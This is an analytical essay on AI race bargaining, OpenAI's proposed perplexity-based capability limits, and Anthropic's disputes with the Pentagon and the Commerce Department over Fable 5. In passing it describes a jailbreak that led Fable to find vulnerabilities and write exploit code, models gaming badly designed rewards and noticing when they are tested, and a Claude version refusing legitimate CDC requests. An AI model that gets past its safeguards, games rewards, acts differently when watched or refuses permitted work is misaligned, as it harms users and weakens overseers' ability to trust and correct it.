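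AI developers hide a lot from each other. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the company's research, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. He notes that the acceleration in AI R&D becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate of the American lead over China, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models private for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

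A developer could prove its strength by showing rivals its model, but they might learn how to copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI already hide their models' full reasoning from customers to prevent copying.

Optimism can also prevent a deal. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and sees no danger in racing, each will demand at least 60% of the prize, and both demands can't be met. If both accept that the race has a 20% chance of destroying the prize, each will settle for 48%, which leaves room for a deal. Better evidence of the danger could therefore make a deal possible even if both sides remain overconfident about winning.

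### Shifting leads

Two sides with no secrets from each other can still fail to agree if they expect the balance of power to change. Suppose A and B are dividing benefits worth 100, which a race would reduce to 80. They are evenly matched today, but both know that A's chance of winning will later rise to 80%. Racing will then be worth 64 to A, so A will demand at least that much. This would leave B with at most 36, and A could push for more because racing would by then be worth only 16 to B. B therefore races now, while racing is still worth 40 to it.

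This is a commitment problem. A would willingly promise B 45 today to avoid a race, but B knows that A would have good reason to break the promise once it was stronger. A small shift in strength need not prevent a deal. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70%, A could settle for 56 and leave B with 44, which is better for B than racing.

AI developers' relative positions could change a lot. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that AI could produce an avalanche of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. The first developer to get them might pull far ahead of its rivals.

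China has a more specific reason to worry, because its developers rely on learning from American models and American developers are trying to stop them. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences, so the gap between American and Chinese models may not widen. But if China expects the gap to widen, it has less reason to trust a deal that it would have to enforce from a weaker position.

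The comparison with war is imperfect because a country can attack before its rival grows stronger, but a developer can't build superintelligence before it knows how. A developer that expects to fall behind therefore can't force an outcome now, while its chances are better. It can still refuse to slow down, steal its rival's models or sabotage the rival's data centres, all of which would make an agreement harder to reach.

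A could solve the problem by paying B in advance. If A gave B 30 now from its other wealth, B could expect at least 46 in total even if A later took 84 of the prize. A would have 54 left after the payment, and both would do better than by racing. For this to work, A must own something valuable enough to give away and be unable to take it back.

### Who controls a superintelligence?

Two countries can split the profits from AI much more easily than they can split control of it. If only one of them can command the world's most capable system, the other has no share in controlling it.

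They could still toss a coin for control, which would be worth 50 to each side before the toss, more than racing. This is one reason Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes cause many wars. But the loser would have nothing, while racing would still be worth 40 to it, so it would want to break the deal. The two sides would again face a commitment problem.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several proposed treaties under which countries would build the most capable models together. Tolga Bilge would give a joint laboratory responsibility for models that take more than 10²³ computing operations to train, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the threshold for their multinational consortium at 10²⁴. Member countries could then bargain over votes and vetoes, but the country that hosts the computers could still seize them.

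### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

An agreement to restrain AI also needs terms precise enough that everyone can tell when someone has broken them. On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would change as safety methods and people's abilities improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

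In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Their reasoning fits Fearon's account of private information, since a careful developer can't tell whether its rivals are being careful too or are using the pause to overtake it.

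OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers calculate its log-perplexity, also called its loss, by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, averaging these over a long text and reversing the sign. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

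Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. His main argument for tracking loss is that a developer can do it without knowing what a model will learn to do next, whereas a developer can test only for abilities it has thought of.

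Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, but developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for doing tasks well, which can make it much more capable without changing the loss.

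*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

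A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The same problem appears with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on loss could also lead developers to adopt worse methods. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan warned that developers could game the measure and would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score. He also cited automated tests in which misaligned behaviour became less common as pretrained models got bigger, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledged that models have also become more aware of being tested, so this is weak evidence that bigger models are safer.

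Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI didn't propose one. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and he wanted to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan would rely instead on a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These seem closer to what people worry about, but an agreement with more measures also gives developers more to argue about, especially when a model is above one limit and below another.

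Rivals would also struggle to compare their losses. Pachocki measured loss on OpenAI's internal code, which other developers don't have, and outsiders can't verify his figures, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. Measuring loss per character would remove that distortion. An independent body could also test every developer's models on the same secret text and publish only whether each model was within the limit. This would protect most commercial secrets, but the body would need access to unreleased models.

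### Checking that rivals comply

It is easier to check how much computing power a developer uses than how capable its models are. Scholefield and colleagues explain that most proposed treaties therefore regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make the advanced ones, so inspectors have a chance of finding them. But the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

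Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, revealed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, to train most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish favours a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers and thinks it would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. But better algorithms would eventually make the lower threshold obsolete too. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues cite would revise thresholds every couple of months, much faster than countries usually amend treaties.

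Tests of a model's abilities measure the danger more directly, but their results are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be harmless in practice. For instance, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Inspectors could choose which models to test closely based on how much computing power was used to train them, though they would miss dangerous models that took little computing power to train.

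To check some promises, inspectors must judge what kind of work researchers are doing. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research doesn't apply to alignment and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt. The objection is fair, because a method that helps models follow instructions better may also make them more useful. An independent assessor inside the company could review the projects, but two honest assessors might classify them differently.

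Amodei wants Congress to require such assessors and give them the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He would also make developers assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and let a regulator block releases that are too dangerous. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. A law solves much of the commitment problem between companies in one country, because a court can punish a company that breaks the rules even after it has become the leader.

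Rivals can agree on some things without a law. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, so it is probably most useful for practices that companies don't expect to burden them much.

No court can make the United States and China keep a deal on AI. They would have to watch each other and threaten to resume racing if they found cheating. The history of arms control suggests that inspections matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That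 treaty lasted more than thirty years before it ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, since people can copy a model in hours and improve it without building anything new. Inspectors also have to find cheating before it produces a decisive lead. Inspections every three months could be enough if a secret project would need a year to gain that lead, but they could easily come too late if faster AI research cut the time to two months.

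### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn are more hopeful about agreements that countries make early. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), they argue that people who don't yet know who will build superintelligence have a reason to agree to share its benefits. The agreement works like insurance, because each side gives up part of an enormous gain if it wins but receives something if it loses. This is a good trade for anyone who prefers a secure fortune to a chance at a much larger one.

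An agreement can benefit both sides even when one is more likely to win. If A has a 70% chance of winning the race for the prize of 100, and racing is worth 56 to A and 24 to B, both do better with a 65–35 split. An early agreement could therefore benefit the United States even though it has the lead.

The weakness of the insurance argument is that the winner has to share the benefits after it knows it has won. Bostrom and colleagues themselves suggest that one actor with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose stability when others couldn't agree, might help the world avoid some catastrophes. An actor that powerful could also ignore its earlier promise to share.

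Even promises to share the gains from extreme success may not last until the success arrives. OpenAI removed its profit caps as the sums involved grew. Its nonprofit got a large stake, so this wasn't simply a broken promise, but it shows that terms can change. A party that wants to secure its portion should ask for equity or voting rights now, because the winner would find those harder to take back than a promise.

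### Gains so large that rivalry loses its point

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could expand resources so much that rivals would gain far more from making the expansion go well than from taking a larger share of the resources.

The argument depends on how much people value more wealth once they are rich. Suppose A and B each have wealth of 1, and each values its wealth by the natural logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. AI will increase their total wealth from 2 to 2,000. They can share it equally, which gives each of them 1,000, or race, which leaves the loser with 1 and the winner with 1,999. The values are about 6.9 for sharing, 7.6 for winning and 0 for losing. Even if the race is perfectly safe, A should race only if its chance of winning is above 91%.

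If AI increased their total wealth only from 2 to 3, A should race with any chance of winning above 58%. The bigger the gains, the more confident of winning a side has to be before racing makes sense.

Large gains also make the commitment problem easier to solve. At even odds, B values the race for 2,000 as much as a guaranteed wealth of about 45, so it will accept a deal if it trusts A to leave it just over 2% of the total. B can believe that promise more easily than a promise of half, because A would gain much less by breaking it.

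The main objection is that some things people want don't become more plentiful as everyone gets richer. Only one country can be the most powerful, however much wealth there is. The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on rank. Security can be similar, since a country that multiplies its drones by a thousand is no safer if its enemy multiplies its own by two thousand. If A and B care only about their shares of the total, increasing the total from 2 to 2,000 doesn't reduce the temptation to race.

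This is a serious objection to Drexler's argument when the rivals are governments. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is about rank, and in the race model a leader who thinks this way has high enmity. Security is less of a problem than rank, because two countries can both be safe when defence is cheaper than attack, and inspections can reassure them further. But nobody knows whether advanced AI will favour defence.

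Drexler's argument works better for companies, whose investors mostly want money. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can profit whichever of them wins and would lose a great deal if a race between them ended in disaster. Founders may be harder to satisfy if they also want to be the people who built superintelligence.

### Trading access for restraint

Countries could also offer access to AI in return for restraint. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Most countries have kept their promises, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

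In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Member countries would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of safe AI with one another, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. Members would receive these benefits continually, so a member that cheated would risk losing future benefits.

The kind of access a country gets to AI determines which side is exposed if the other breaks the agreement. If an American company runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off a country that breaks the rules, but it can also cut off one that has kept them. By then, the country may have lost the engineers it would need to build its own model. If the country receives chips or a copy of the model instead, they are hard to take back, but it is also hard to stop the country from misusing them.

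China, which has already turned away approved Nvidia chips, would probably want a share of control as well as access, and the United States has shown no sign of offering to share control. Countries without frontier developers have more reason to accept access in exchange for restraint. Few of them could soon build the models they would be giving up, which also means their restraint would do little to slow the race.

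## Disputes between governments and companies over use and access

A country that relies on American models depends on the US government as well as on the company that sells them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, against the company's wishes, and for nearly three weeks almost nobody could use them. Anthropic had already had one big dispute with the Trump administration that year, when it refused to let the military use its models for two purposes and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

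### The Pentagon contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin gives the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

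That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic defended its limits by arguing that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei also told officials that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

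Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to it. Anthropic says that operational decisions belong to the military.

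If Michael's account of the phone calls is right, the Pentagon had a legitimate grievance. A commander who had to call a company in San Francisco during a missile attack would have good reason to look for another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March.

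### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| Law | Court | Decision | Present effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10, on national security systems | Federal district court in California | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 | The designation remains in force |

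In the California case, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael wrote the memo, although Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

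The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later accepted that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case was essentially that it did not trust the company.

Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military, which would imply that the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it. But a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that dependence makes the distrust matter more. A fear of sabotage is much harder to reconcile with Michael's email to Anthropic the day after the designation, in which he said of a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

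The Washington court read the law before it more broadly. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, but held that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks it considered authorised and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates.

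Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The majority's fear has some basis, because training affects what a model refuses to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the two limits in the Pentagon's terms were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The same reasoning could also justify blacklisting any developer that officials stopped trusting, since every developer trains its own models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the decision could extend to other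 American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it on defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

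### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defending software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

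Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about the models on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown because it was Anthropic's investor and supplier, which makes its warning more credible. But it had also invested in OpenAI, so its interests were mixed.

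The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

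At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can receive and can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Export controls let the government act quickly, but the order restricted access by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. Its terms barred a Canadian hospital's security team from using Fable but did not stop an American criminal from using it.

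Officials blamed the export controls on Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official said the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

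Trump had signed that order on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown. It set up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to the Associated Press (2026), so Anthropic can't have legally breached the framework. Officials might still have expected more cooperation from a company that campaigns for safety testing, though Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

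Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but The Decoder reports that over 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter asking for an end to the controls.

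Anthropic also objected to the process, since Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law that makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every frontier developer from releasing new ones.

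The evidence of danger looks weak in hindsight, but officials had about a day to judge a report from a company with no obvious reason to exaggerate. If Sacks is right, Amodei had also turned down their request to deal with it voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, calls the affair "about as stupid as it could have been" and describes the supposed jailbreak as just asking the model to fix some code. He still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked.

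### How access returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

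At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, computing power for joint research, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Bove points out that the company was preparing to list its shares and had good commercial reasons to end the dispute. Its promises are therefore poor evidence that it came to agree with the order.

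Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Government vetting remained officially voluntary, but a developer would find it hard to refuse officials who had just forced a rival's best models offline. Officials had gained much of the power of a licensing system without a law specifying which models are too dangerous, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal.

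Better technical standards could help. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and to find. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. But under this plan, the companies would write the standard that officials use to judge the companies' products.

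### The case for letting the government decide

The argument that an elected government should decide how to use AI for military and security purposes has four premises.

1. People disagree about which uses are acceptable, so somebody has to make the final decision.
2. The decision can cost lives and liberties throughout the country, so whoever makes it should answer to the whole country.
3. Voters can remove a government, but they cannot remove a company's directors.
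4. A supplier that puts conditions on technology the military depends on takes part of the decision for itself.

If all four are true, a company that supplies the military should let it use the product for any lawful purpose. Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but worries that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses.

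The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true, but it equates the executive with the whole public. Congress writes the laws and courts apply them, and people voted for Trump for many reasons unrelated to AI surveillance. In Section 3252, Congress required the Pentagon to explain the risk to congressional committees and consider less intrusive measures before excluding a supplier, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any. Still, these limits on Hegseth give power to Congress and the courts rather than to Anthropic. In the other case, the majority thought Congress had left this kind of judgment to the defence secretary.

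Another objection is that the law lags behind what AI can do, so a use can be lawful only because legislators never imagined it. As an invented example, suppose an analyst needs an hour to profile one person from data the government can lawfully buy, while a model can do it for $1. Profiling all 330 million Americans would occupy 165,000 analysts for a year, but with the model it would cost $330 million. Congress might never have banned such a project because nobody could have carried it out before AI.

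This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "all lawful uses" when it is applied to surveillance. It matters less for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's main objection was that the models are unreliable, which the Pentagon can test for itself. It also justifies waiting only until Congress decides. If legislators openly debated mass surveillance and approved it, Anthropic could no longer say that the law was out of date.

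Anthropic could still refuse to take part, because suppliers may generally decline work. That freedom undermines the fourth premise whenever the military can use another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Anthropic's limits on what it would sell therefore had little effect on what the military could do.

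Both sides and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to end its contract with Anthropic. It went much further by telling every defence contractor not to do business with the company. A supplier's right to decline offers little protection if the customer can respond by driving away the supplier's other customers.

The fourth premise would be much stronger if no other company could provide what the military needed. The premise would also be stronger if the few companies that build frontier models all imposed the same limits, because together they would be making national policy. In either situation, the government would have a reasonable case for compelling a company to supply the military, preferably under a law Congress had passed for that purpose.

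### The case for letting the company decide

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it knows its models best, that using them for autonomous weapons or surveillance would do serious harm, and that nobody should have to help with something they believe is wrong. Anthropic's knowledge of its models supports the limit on autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a task should say so and has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. But knowing what Claude can do gives Anthropic's engineers no special authority on how surveillance policy should balance privacy against security.

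Anthropic answers to its founders, its trust and its investors, and most Americans have no say in choosing them. The company seems to have been sincere, since it estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, but that does not give it the right to decide for anyone else.

People who admire Anthropic's stand might object if a company with different politics claimed the same freedom to decline. One developer might forbid the army to use its model to defend an ally whose government the developer disliked. Another might supply the army only if the government dropped an antitrust case against the company.

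That freedom is easiest to defend when a supplier announces a few general limits in advance and lets the customer leave. Anthropic's two limits largely meet this standard, but granting exceptions by telephone would not, because the company would then be judging individual operations, as the Pentagon accused it of wanting to do.

The June dispute was different because Anthropic was trying to sell a product, and the people an attack would hurt had not agreed to the risk. A company's freedom to decline work does not include a right to release a dangerous model. The fact that nobody elected Anthropic therefore matters much more here, and the company itself agrees that the government should be able to block releases. But the objection that the executive branch is not the whole public also matters more, because Congress had not set up a licensing system for AI models and a few officials made up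 the procedure in an afternoon.

### Foreign users had no vote

None of this helps users in Berlin or Nairobi, who cannot vote for the US government or for Anthropic's directors. Yet one letter from Lutnick could take away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's older models stayed online, which limited the damage for customers such as Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

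The order's wording also covered foreign officials. It applied to the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute because they were foreign nationals, even though the institute had helped test Fable before its launch. When Mythos became available again, American organisations got access first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners, who needed the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

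Bove reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. This falls well short of what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment, because it leaves out the interests of most of the people the model affects. Foreign customers can reasonably wonder what will happen when their interests differ from America's.

Foreign users had one accidental protection in June. Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, so American businesses lost access too and had their own reasons to want the models back. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks for users. If developers add them, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and far fewer Americans would complain.

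Other governments have little power to intervene when the US government tells an American company to withhold an AI model. The European Union's AI Act allows regulators to fine a developer or restrict its model in Europe, but they cannot make the company supply the model.

European governments were already worried about depending on American technology. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres, which is large for a public programme but much smaller than Anthropic's spending commitments alone.

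A cheaper option is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where an order like Lutnick's would not affect them. But the best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. The June order gave foreign customers a reason to turn to them anyway. The order probably did little to stop attackers, if Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable. Mowshowitz argued that every day Fable stayed offline further damaged the world's trust in American AI.

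But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous once it has been released. Countries that want both secure access and some control over dangerous models would need a say in decisions like Lutnick's, or at least advance notice of them. Anthropic hopes its new arrangements will be the start of a template for "effective global coordination", but its promises of early access and joint testing are to the US government.

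## How AI could free a small group from depending on everyone else

Foreign users had no say in the June shutdown, partly because the officials who ordered it did not depend on them. Some researchers worry that AI could leave most people in the same position with their own governments and employers.

Their argument starts from the fact that governments need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to pay taxes, and company owners need staff. These people can refuse to cooperate, so rulers and owners have had to offer them something in return, such as wages, public services or a vote. If AI could do the same work, rulers and owners would have less reason to offer anything, and most people would lose much of their leverage.

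### Where the leverage comes from

OpenAI's employees used this kind of leverage in November 2023, when their threat to leave made the board reinstate Sam Altman. They overrode a board whose job was to represent the public, so people with leverage don't always use it for everyone's benefit.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) writes that capital and labour have depended on each other throughout history. The Industrial Revolution destroyed traditional ways of life and brought the threat of socialist revolution, which he says the advanced economies built welfare states to prevent. Technology has also changed whom rulers need. After Japan's Meiji restoration of 1868, conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat the samurai, the country's hereditary warriors, who soon lost their place in society.

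Being needed is not enough to give people leverage, though. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers, but those workers had very little leverage because the owners could punish anyone who refused to work. People also have to withhold their cooperation together, which Olson thought was hard for large groups.

People also have protections besides their work. Rich countries spend a lot on pensioners and children, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and most people care about their families. Replacing workers would therefore remove one source of leverage, perhaps the most important one, but leave others in place.

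### Whom rulers reward

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a more exact account of how dependence affects policy. In its model, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support she needs to stay in power. A leader can give her supporters private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or provide public goods that benefit everybody, such as the rule of law.

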